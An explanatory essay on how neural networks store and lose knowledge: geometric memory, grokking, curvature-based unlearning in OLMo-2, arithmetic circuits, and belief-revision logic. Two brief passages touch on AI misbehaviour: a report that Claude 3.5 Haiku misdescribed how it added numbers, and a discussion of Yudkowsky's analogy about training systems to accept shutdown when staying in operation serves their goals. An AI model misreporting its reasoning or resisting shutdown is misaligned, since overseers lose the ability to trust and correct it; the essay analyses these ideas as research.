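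A table makes this task hard to learn. To find the first step, the network has to look up the item before the end of the path, then the item before that, and so on back to the centre, before it gives any answer. The number of possible combinations of lookups grows exponentially with the length of the path. Until the network has the whole combination right, its answer is no better than a guess, so training gives no signal about which parts are correct. When the team forced the network to use a table by fixing the items' codes at arbitrary values, the network failed.

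The hardness argument is informal. The mathematical results behind it mostly concern worst cases in a large class of problems, and do not prove that this one is hard. But transformers do fail at a related task, in which the prompt contains a new star each time. Even with only 2 to 20 paths, they choose the first step at random.

The task is easy if the network's map places all the items on one path close together, because the network then only has to pick the neighbour of the centre that is nearest to the end item. The team measured the positions and found that the end of a path was closer to the first item on its own path than to the first items on other paths, even for paths that the network had never seen in full. The same pattern appeared in networks that had learned only pairs of neighbours, without any path-finding.

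### Why would a network prefer the map?

A table and a geometric map fit the training data equally well, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unexplained why networks tend to learn the geometric map, because the usual reasons don't apply. Practice at finding paths is not the cause, since the geometric map appears without it. Lack of space is not the cause either, since an earlier theoretical result shows that a layer about 400 numbers wide can store roughly 400² = 160,000 links as a table, and the training map with 50,000 items has about 50,000 links, or 100,000 counting both directions. The team also trained very small networks on maps of about 15 items. These networks could store the links as a table when the codes were fixed, but they formed a geometric map when the codes could change.

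Networks seem to learn the table before the map. In the small networks with fixed codes, training found the table in two steps, while the map took 100 steps or more to form.

The map saves little or no space compared with a table, so the remaining explanation, that the map is shorter, is weak. For a star or a ring, the table takes at most about twice as much information as the map, and in some cases the same amount. The school method of addition is shorter than a table of sums, but these links are arbitrary, so knowing some of them does not reveal the others. Geometric memory is therefore not compressed structure in the full sense used here, although its parts are shared and it relates items that never occurred together in training.

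The team has a partial explanation from a simpler, two-layer network. Training gradually strengthened the broad patterns in its map and weakened the local ones, even when nothing required this. But this network cannot hold an ordinary lookup table, so the explanation doesn't show why a deeper network, which can, would form a map instead. The transformers' maps were also less orderly than the simpler network's. The team suspects this is because transformers combine the map with some associative memory.

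Whether a network stores a table or a map also depends on the training setup. On a ring of 15 items, a network that started with large random codes and learned slowly stored a pure table. Faster learning, or a penalty on large weights, made its storage more map-like. With small starting codes, the network formed a map without either.

### How far does this apply to ordinary facts?

The cleanest evidence for geometric memory comes from artificial maps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained small and medium-sized networks from scratch on maps of symbols, mostly arranged in stars. On a harder version, whose paths kept branching, the networks did better than chance but worse than on the star. The team does not know whether the results extend to large language models, where names break into several pieces and the same relationship can be worded in many ways.

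The reversal curse suggests a limit to geometric storage. A dot product is the same in both directions, so a purely geometric store would automatically link Pfeiffer back to Cruise. But on the large stars, the networks found paths only when training included every link in both directions. With forward links alone, they did poorly even at following a path back to the centre. Small networks formed maps from one direction alone, so it is unclear whether the missing links prevented large networks from forming a map or only from using it.

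The answer probably also depends on how a fact connects with others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that associative memory is enough to explain how transformers handle unconnected facts, and that geometry seems necessary only when facts depend on one another. A list of countries and their capitals is a set of separate pairs, so a map offers little advantage over a table. A map should help more with family trees and transport networks, which contain long chains of links. Yet language models have had only mixed success with questions that require combining two stored facts without writing out the steps, such as finding the telephone code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace. Such questions should be easier if all the models' facts lay on one good map.

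The team expects geometric storage to make single facts harder to edit or delete. It cites earlier work in which editing was difficult in networks that had memorised rings of links, but it did not test deletion itself. It is also unclear how to separate lookup entries from geometric structure in a network with many layers, so nobody can yet say how much of a language model's knowledge is stored in each form.

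## Can memorised items be told apart from general computation in the weights?

Memorised content can be removed without harming anything else only if it differs measurably from general computation in the weights. The clearest example of such a difference comes from small networks trained to add, where researchers could track a general procedure replacing memorised answers.

### Grokking

In modular addition with the numbers 0 to 112, 55 + 71 gives 126, which wraps round to 126 − 113 = 13 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). Small networks trained on problems like this sometimes answer every training example correctly but fail on new ones, then begin to get the new ones right after much more training. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this delayed change in *Grokking* (2022) and named it *grokking*.

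Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all its training sums right, but it did badly on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The network had about 225,000 weights, which is plenty of room for a table of the training answers, since these take only about 26,000 bits.

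The procedure it eventually learned treats addition as rotation. Each number *a* has an angle *wa* on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles using these identities:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

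One of the values of *k* in the trained network was 14. With that value, the cosine and sine are 0.39 and −0.92 for 55, and 0.29 and −0.96 for 71:

0.39 × 0.29 − (−0.92) × (−0.96) = −0.77

(−0.92) × 0.29 + 0.39 × (−0.96) = −0.64

These are the cosine and sine for 13. The network then gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer. But 21 scores 0.998 on this circle, so the network adds the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores about 1.4.

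### Measuring the two parts separately

The network's scores can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The rotation procedure uses only the frequencies of its five circles, while memorised answers spread across all frequencies. Nanda and colleagues could therefore test each part separately while the network contained both. They tested the procedure by deleting every wave except those of the five circles. They then tested the memorised answers by deleting only the five circles' waves and measuring the error on the training sums.

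| Passes through the data | Error of the procedure alone | Error of the memorised part alone, on training sums | Error of the whole network on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

So the procedure was forming for thousands of passes before the network could answer new sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised part, which added noise that overwhelmed the procedure's answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped when training removed that noise.

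The removal depends on *weight decay*, a common training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. A part of the network survives only if it reduces the error enough to offset the shrinking. The general procedure solves the task with smaller weights than the memorised answers need, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks never grokked. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this explanation also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general procedure goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too little data.

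By the end of training, deleting everything except the five circles' waves reduced the network's error by 70%. Deleting the ten directions in the activations that carry the circles' sines and cosines made the network do worse than random guessing. The finished network therefore has no entry for 55 + 71 to delete, though it probably had one earlier if that sum was in its training data.

This way of separating the two parts only works for someone who already knows the procedure the network uses. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network and used them to examine earlier versions of it. Nobody knows the procedures behind most of what a language model does.

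### Curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a difference between memorised items and general computation that can be found without knowing the procedure. Their method starts from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A direction in weight space is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. The loss has high curvature in a direction if a small step that way makes it rise steeply, and the direction is flat if the loss hardly changes.

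Earlier studies found that memorised examples are sharp when taken one at a time, because a small change to the relevant weights makes the model lose the exact answer. But when the loss is averaged over many examples, it is flatter in a direction that only one memorised example uses than in a direction they all use. Suppose a model has 10,000 training examples, and a step of size *t* in one direction raises the loss on a single memorised example by 100*t*² and affects no other. The average loss then rises by only 0.01*t*². If a step of the same size in a shared direction raises the loss on every example by *t*², the average also rises by *t*², which is 100 times as much.

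Measuring curvature directly is impractical, because a million weights would need a table with a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller tables for each weight matrix *W*. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text and recorded the activations *a* entering the matrix and the gradients *g* at its output, which measure how strongly each output affects the loss. They then computed

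*A* = average of *aa*ᵀ and *G* = average of *gg*ᵀ

Table *A* breaks down into input patterns *v*ⱼ, each with a strength *μ*ⱼ, and table *G* into output patterns *u*ᵢ with strengths *λ*ᵢ. Each pairing of an output pattern with an input pattern is one component of the weight matrix:

*W* = sum of *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ

The curvature of a component is approximately *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ. The edit keeps components in descending order of curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets *C*ᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. For example, if the output strengths are 8 and 1 and the input strengths are 5 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 40, 8, 5 and 1. The first accounts for 74% of the total, so an edit that keeps at least 60% would zero the other three.

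The team applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training text. The edit kept 60% of the curvature in two weight matrices in each of three late feed-forward layers. The method doesn't require a list of content to forget, although the team used some known memorised passages to choose the layers and the cut-off.

Before the edit, the flattest and most curved components all responded to both memorised text and other text, differing only in how strongly. In one late layer, the flattest half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

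### What the edit removed

The team tested the edit on passages the model could continue word for word, some from its training text and others historical quotations. For comparison, they ran BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that takes a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off. They also tried keeping only the strongest components of the weight matrices, without measuring curvature. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

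| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Strongest components | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet was trained on passages like those in the first column but on none of the quotations, and it left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit removed most of both the passages and the quotations, which suggests that memorised texts share a recognisable trace in the weights even when their contents are unrelated. Keeping the strongest components worked about as well in this model, so curvature isn't the only way to find that trace. In a smaller model with about 1 billion weights, curvature had a clearer advantage, leaving 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% for keeping the strongest components.

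Counting only exact recitations makes the edit look somewhat cleaner than it was. The edited model still got at least three quarters of the tokens right in 23.8% of the quotations, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose by 20%. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

The same method gave a cleaner result in an image classifier with 86 million weights. The team trained it on photographs after giving 10% of them random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. Before the edit, the network gave the memorised label to 81.6% of the randomly labelled photographs, and afterwards to 3.5%. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the memorised labels had been interfering with general classification.

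After the edit, the network also gave the correct label to 66.5% of the mislabelled photographs, up from 10.5%, although it had never seen those correct labels in training. Its general computation could evidently classify most of these photographs, but the memorised labels had been overriding it, as *sang* overrides the *-ed* rule for English past tenses. Image classifiers trained with stronger weight decay also tended to separate memorised items from general computation more sharply, which fits the role of weight decay in grokking.

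### Facts and arithmetic

Most of what people want from a language model is neither reciting text nor pure logic. Merullo and colleagues ran the edited language model on a range of tests and compared its scores with the original's.

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
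| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The two rows on factual questions are the most informative comparison because both use the same set of trivia questions. The model's score fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when it had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it could read the relevant Wikipedia article. The edit mostly damaged the stored facts and mostly spared the ability to find an answer in a text.

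The edit damaged some facts far more than others. Accuracy on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by only a few points, whereas accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. This could mean the model stores common facts in a more general form, but the method would probably produce the same pattern even if the model stored both kinds identically, because a fact that appears in many texts contributes more to the average curvature. The edit sorts components by how much the model's performance on the training text as a whole depends on them, which is only a rough guide to whether they hold lookup entries.

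Arithmetic raises the same problem. In one test question, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, while its score on true-or-false logic rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

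The model may have memorised many sums as separate entries and lost them along with the quotations. Or it may have a general mechanism for adding that few texts use, which would also look flat on average. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Research on how language models add supports the second, though the mechanism it describes includes small lookup tables.

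### How language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number by its positions on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line ordered by size. The number 17, for example, is at 1 on the first circle, 2 on the second, 7 on the third and 17 on the fourth. The models appear to add by rotating these circles, much as the small network did after grokking.

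In GPT-J, the model the researchers examined most closely, attention heads mainly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into the circles that represent the sum, and later layers turn those into an answer. When the researchers deleted the circles and the line from the activations for one of the numbers, the model did about as badly as when they deleted those activations entirely. This description fitted some other tasks less well, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

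Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that a circle of period 2 is useful, even though the circle of period 100 can already distinguish every number in this range, because large circles are imprecise. On the largest one, 16, 17 and 18 are almost in the same place, and the circle for odd and even numbers helps separate them. Goodfire is the company where Merullo and colleagues work, and the article explains the 28 adding units that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activity for "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it works with months, because those sums are always small.

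Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, which it finds with a small lookup table. Anthropic's researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, that one internal component responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and supports answers ending in 5. The same component was active in very different texts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

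This component stores the answer for one pair of digits, but deleting it would remove more than one sum, because it covers 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, as well as dates and tables unrelated to arithmetic exercises. The model's account of its method is also unreliable. When it was asked how it got 95, its explanation was that it added the units and carried the 1, but the researchers found it using the same two pathways as before.

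Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles and Nikankin and colleagues' overlapping heuristics partly describe the same thing, since a unit that responds to even numbers is tracking position on a circle of period 2. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the circles are only a partial explanation, because other units respond to ranges of numbers or to particular results. They also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, as the rotation procedure replaced memorised answers in grokking. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually and explained most of the model's arithmetic at every stage they examined. The first of those stages was 23,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run, so the model could still have gone through a brief memorising phase before then.

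Neither account includes the explicit carrying step of the school method. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that the training data of large models never forced them to learn systematic carrying. In its experiments, a small network trained only on multiplication learned to represent the carried digit when the format left a space before each digit of the answer. However, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when language models add several numbers, their activations group by the digit they are about to write, and within each group by the amount carried in. Large models may therefore track carries without using the school method.

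All this machinery works for many different sums but occupies a small part of the network. The 28 units in Llama make up about 0.2% of one feed-forward layer. Most text contains no sums, so components like these could easily end up among the flat components. Merullo and colleagues didn't trace which parts of OLMo's arithmetic their edit removed, but the damage is what we would expect if the edit had deleted some shared machinery along with memorised text.

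### Selecting a single item

The curvature method can reduce memorised text in general, but it can't target a single passage. Averaging over the training text makes memorised content look flat, but it also discards the information about which example each direction belongs to. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* says the edit may be heavy-handed and may miss some memorised examples. A follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), treats general reduction of memorisation as a separate problem from unlearning.

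A related result from image generators suggests the same conclusion. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how sharply the loss changes when the input image changes, rather than when the weights change. This measure indicated when a generator had started to memorise its training images, but not how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

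According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a memorised paragraph has no single location in a language model. Certain words in the prompt trigger later words in the passage, and the model's general knowledge of language fills the gaps. Deleting the links between these words may still leave enough for the model to reconstruct some of the text, and deleting the general knowledge would damage its other writing. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) found that ordinary training can make memorised text hard to separate from general language ability, and proposes giving memorised text its own part of the network from the start of training. Facts that a model holds in a geometric map could be even harder to isolate.

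BalancedSubnet starts from a list of chosen passages, but its edit was not precise either. When Merullo and colleagues prompted the edited model with memorised text, it often output the word "measure" over and over, and sometimes did the same with ordinary text.

The curvature edit produced more natural text, but nobody could control what the model kept or lost. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the edited model put Privet Drive in London and then continued the original sentence. It lost the witches' chant from *Macbeth* after the first line, but it could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution and name the capital of France.

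## If one belief is removed, what else has to go?

Even if an edit could remove one belief from a network and leave everything else unchanged, the model might still infer that belief from the rest. What else has to go is therefore a question of logic, and it arises whether the network stores knowledge as lookup entries or as compressed structure. It matters most for conclusions that follow from other things the model knows. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's date of birth, can usually be removed alone because nothing else implies it.

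### Giving up a conclusion

The standard theory of such changes is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents what someone believes as a set of sentences. It calls the removal of a sentence *contraction*. Take these three:

*p*: Dallas is in Texas.

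if *p* then *q*: If Dallas is in Texas, then Austin is the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

*q*: Austin is the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

Crossing out *q* alone doesn't get rid of it, because anyone who still accepts *p* and "if *p* then *q*" can derive it again. One of those two must also go, but logic doesn't determine which. Someone who drops *p* no longer believes that Dallas is in Texas, while someone who drops the conditional in effect no longer knows what the capital of Texas is.

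To choose which beliefs to give up, AGM first finds the *remainders*, the largest subsets of the original beliefs that do not imply *q*. Here there are two, one containing only *p* and the other only the conditional. A selection function then picks the best remainders, and the contraction keeps only the beliefs they share. This leaves one premise if the function picks one remainder and neither if it picks both, since the two have no beliefs in common.

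The theory requires the result not to imply *q* and to contain nothing new, but it doesn't supply the ranking of remainders. Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power first, so a law of nature would normally be kept over a single observation. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues used a crude ranking of this sort, since it kept the components that predictions across the whole training text depended on most. A request to delete a fact from a model usually specifies only the conclusion to remove, with no ranking, so whoever makes the edit has to choose which premises to give up.

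### Belief bases and their closures

A *belief base* is a list of sentences that someone accepts in their own right. Its *closure* is everything that follows from them, including many statements that nobody would bother to think about. For example, anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is committed to "Either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". The philosopher Isaac Levi described the closure as what a person is committed to believing, which is more than the person actually believes.

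A base can contain general rules as well as single facts, so the distinction between base and closure is not the same as the one between lookup entries and compressed structure. A table of 810,000 sums and the school method of addition can both serve as bases, though the method is much shorter and has the same sums in its closure. No network stores its closure, and the trouble models have combining two stored facts shows that they derive only part of it.

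When a system derives many beliefs from a few facts and rules, removing one belief means losing others too. For example, the school method of addition derives 347 + 286 = 633 from three digit facts (7 + 6 = 13, 4 + 8 = 12 and 3 + 2 = 5) and the carrying rule. Removing any of these four would block the answer. Losing the carrying rule would damage by far the most other sums, so it is plainly the wrong choice, but there is no logical reason to remove one digit fact rather than another. If the sums were stored in a lookup table instead, removing this one would mean deleting only its row.

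Two bases can also have the same closure and respond differently to a change. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe's base contains the beliefs that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob's base contains the first belief and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Abe and Bob would give the same answer to any question about the vote. Then both learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, while Bob concludes that she won't.

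Two language models could likewise give the same answer to every test question and then diverge after the same edit. To predict what an edit will do, we therefore need to know which answers the model stores independently and which it derives, in addition to the answers themselves.

The most disputed part of AGM is the *recovery* principle, which says that if someone gives up a belief and later accepts it again, all the beliefs lost with it come back. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Under recovery, the reader would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, which seems wrong. Contracting a belief base avoids this because it removes both details from the list, and the later report doesn't restore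 them. Recovery would be a serious problem for someone deleting knowledge from a model, because teaching the model one vague consequence of the deleted facts would restore the details.

### A belief that no line of code contains

Contraction assumes that each belief is an identifiable sentence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a case with no such sentence. The designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the program contained nothing with roughly that meaning.

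*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways a program could contain information without representing it explicitly. What deleting such a "belief" would involve depends on which of these applies.

| Source of the habit | What one would have to change | What else would change |
|---|---|---|
| The program follows an instruction to bring the queen out early, but has no record of it to reason with | The instruction | Little |
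| The program considers its least valuable pieces first, but its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it soon gets to the queen | The scoring | Move choices throughout the game |
| The program tries to control the centre with weak tactics, and good opponents respond in ways that force the queen out | The tactics for the centre | Most of the program's opening play |

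In the last two cases, the thing to change is not specific to queens. The last case also depends on the opponents, and the habit might never appear against weak ones.

Cummins denied that the chess program believes it should bring its queen out, even when it has an explicit instruction to do so. The program runs the instruction but cannot use it as a premise or weigh evidence against it. Cummins seems right if a belief has to play a part in further inference. In that case contraction has no premise to remove, and one can only alter whatever produces the habit. Leela's preference for safe moves is probably a habit of this kind, and counteracting it made the network fail some puzzles it had solved before.

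A habit can also outlast the belief behind it. Cummins compared a novice and an expert repairing an appliance. The novice believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and infers that the plug needs checking. The expert checks the plug out of habit whenever an appliance fails to start. Deleting the belief would leave the novice stuck but wouldn't affect the expert. Similarly, a model that can no longer state a fact may still act in ways that depended on learning it.

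### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

Dennett's program had a habit that nobody had explicitly written into it. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that a neural network can likewise store even plain statements of fact without any part of the network representing a particular one. They started from the ordinary view of belief, on which a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The ordinary view also allows us to ask whether a particular belief led to a particular conclusion.

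To challenge this, they trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 adjustable numbers in total. They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs".

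The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of Network B held the added proposition. Ramsey and colleagues argued that each weight helps encode many propositions and each proposition is spread over many weights, so it makes no sense to ask whether the network used one proposition in reaching an answer. They concluded that if human memory works this way, beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them do not exist, but they did not argue that it does.

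The comparison between the networks is weaker than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even after training on identical data. A better test would have added the seventeenth proposition to Network A's training and recorded which weights changed.

The propositions also follow a pattern. Network A correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was in its training data, so it had stored more than a list of 16 separate entries. Every attribute that belongs to cats and dogs has at least four 1s in its code, and every attribute that belongs to fish in the first 16 propositions has exactly two. A network could therefore get all 16 right by combining the number of 1s with whether the animal is a fish. Ramsey and colleagues did not report whether Network A worked this way. If it did,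 deleting "Dogs have legs" would be like deleting one sum from the school method, and the experiment would provide little evidence about arbitrary facts.

#### The replies

Ramsey and colleagues anticipated the objection that a network might store propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed. A word processor, for example, can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still erase that sentence alone. They conceded that finding such a scheme in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show that one was likely.

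Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejected a different step, arguing that even if no separate part of a network holds a proposition, the distributed pattern that holds it can still have its own effects. Egan compared this to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the disease even though its chemical structure may not look like a natural unit to a biochemist. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, replied with a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple network with distributed storage where one can add or delete a single representation. An obvious objection is that anything one can switch separately in such a network is not really distributed.

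Egan also questioned whether people ever lose just one belief. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Both beliefs follow from the first and have no other support, so in a belief base they disappear automatically with it. A deletion that left them in place would be incomplete.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that we can identify the belief behind an action without finding it in the network, by asking whether the person would have acted without it. If not, the belief caused the action. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replied with a detective story. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers from the fact about the train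 that the butler is lying. Without his belief about the train, Clouseau might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train did not cause his conclusion.

The same problem affects experiments that silence part of a network. If the network still gives the answer, the silenced part may have been producing it until another part took over. When Nikankin and colleagues silenced one type of arithmetic heuristic, the network still gave most of the answers that heuristic had supported.

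Later experiments have shown that asking which representation a network used makes more sense than Ramsey and colleagues thought. When Anthropic's researchers replaced a model's representation of Texas with one of California, its answer changed to match. But they changed activations, which are temporary. Ramsey and colleagues had already argued that activations cannot be beliefs, because people still believe that kangaroos are marsupials while thinking about something else. Lasting knowledge is stored in the weights, and Nanda and colleagues failed to work out how a model uses its weights to look up which sport an athlete plays.

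*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, from ICLR Blogposts, applies the distributed view to language models, arguing that no location holds "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and that forgetting in a network is closer to suppression than to deletion. The essay offers no experiments, and its conclusion is too general. After Merullo and colleagues edited the image classifier, it gave almost none of its memorised labels and was more accurate on new photographs. Distributed storage makes it harder to find the right change to the weights, but doesn't prove that none exists.

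### Can a reasoner believe that 222 + 222 = 555?

Adding a false exception raises the same problem as deleting a true conclusion, because the system's other knowledge keeps producing the true answer. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines a system that has solved so many arithmetic problems that its machinery reflects the common core of arithmetic. Someone then tries to train it to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Yudkowsky grants that this might work on one range of problems, but expects the exception to break on new problems far outside that range.

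The conflict takes only a few lines to derive:

222 + 222 = 444, by the ordinary rules

222 + 222 = 555, by the exception

444 = 555, since both equal 222 + 222

0 = 111, subtracting 444 from each side

0 = 1, dividing by 111

0 = *n*, multiplying by any number *n*

Every number now equals zero, so any number is a correct answer to any sum. In AGM, the closure of any contradictory belief set contains every sentence in the language. A reasoner who accepts the exception, keeps the ordinary rules and draws all the consequences therefore has no usable arithmetic.

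One way out is to change what addition means. Let *x* ⊕ *y* equal *x* + *y* for every pair of numbers, except that 222 ⊕ 222 = 555. This definition contains no contradiction, but the way one groups the numbers now affects the result:

(222 ⊕ 221) ⊕ 1 = 443 ⊕ 1 = 444

222 ⊕ (221 ⊕ 1) = 222 ⊕ 222 = 555

The new operation also fails at counting, because two heaps of 222 apples still make 444 apples. A system that needed to count them would have good reason to go back to ordinary addition under another name. It could also get 444 indirectly, for example by multiplying both numbers by 4, adding 888 and 888 to get 1,776, and dividing by 4. To protect the exception, someone would have to block every such indirect calculation. Leaving the answer blank instead of changing it to 555 would have the same problem.

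#### People and networks do hold exceptions

The other way out is to accept the contradiction and not draw its consequences. Belief bases allow this because two contradictory bases can contain different sentences even though they have the same closure, and someone who never works out the closure can go on using most of either base. People often do this. Ramsey and colleagues point out that a person can have long believed that the keys are in the refrigerator and still keep looking for them in the bedroom.

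Neural networks can also hold contradictions. Before the edit, the image classifier had both memorised labels and general mechanisms that contradicted them, and the conflict made it only slightly less accurate on new photographs. A network doesn't derive everything that follows from its outputs, so one contradictory answer doesn't necessarily lead to others.

If Yudkowsky's claim were only about what a system can output, it would be wrong, because a programmer could make any calculator answer 555 to 222 + 222 with one extra instruction. The claim is much stronger for a system that uses the answer. If the system believes that 222 + 222 = 555, it should also conclude that 222 + 222 + 1 = 556, and each such conclusion conflicts with more of ordinary arithmetic. If it draws no such conclusions, the exception can stay isolated, but then it is hardly a belief. The system might recite 555 when asked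 but use 444 in its plans, which would mean the true answer had been suppressed, not removed.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is an analogy for corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. He was concerned with training a capable system to accept shutdown while it pursues goals that shutdown would defeat. How well the analogy works depends on whether accepting shutdown conflicts with the rest of the system's reasoning as 555 conflicts with neighbouring sums. Observations can show that a sum is wrong but can't refute a preference. Yudkowsky draws much the same contrast in the essay, noting that many different goals are equally coherent. But he thinks shutdown is a special case because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, an argument that the arithmetic can't settle.

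### Working out a fact that nobody stated

Yudkowsky's regeneration test is whether someone could rebuild a piece of knowledge after losing it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave language models the related task of inferring a fact that their new training data never stated. In one experiment, the data consisted of distances between an unnamed city and known cities. After training, the model could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning.

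In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of *x* and *f*(*x*) could define the function *f* and calculate its inverse. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complicated structures, but it means that censoring the documents that state a fact may not keep that fact out of a model.

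The Paris experiment also shows how much one might have to delete. One exact distance places the city somewhere on a circle, two usually narrow it to two points, and a third normally decides between them. With ten distances in the training data, someone who wanted to hide the city would have to delete at least eight. Even that would fail if one of the two remaining points were in the sea, because the city would have to be at the other.

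The belief that the coin is biased rests on many flips rather than a small set of premises, and no single flip implies it. If 70 of 100 flips came up heads, deleting one of the heads leaves 69 out of 99, which looks about as biased. One would have to delete 40 heads to make the coin look fair, so removing the belief means removing much of the evidence.

#### Deep unlearning

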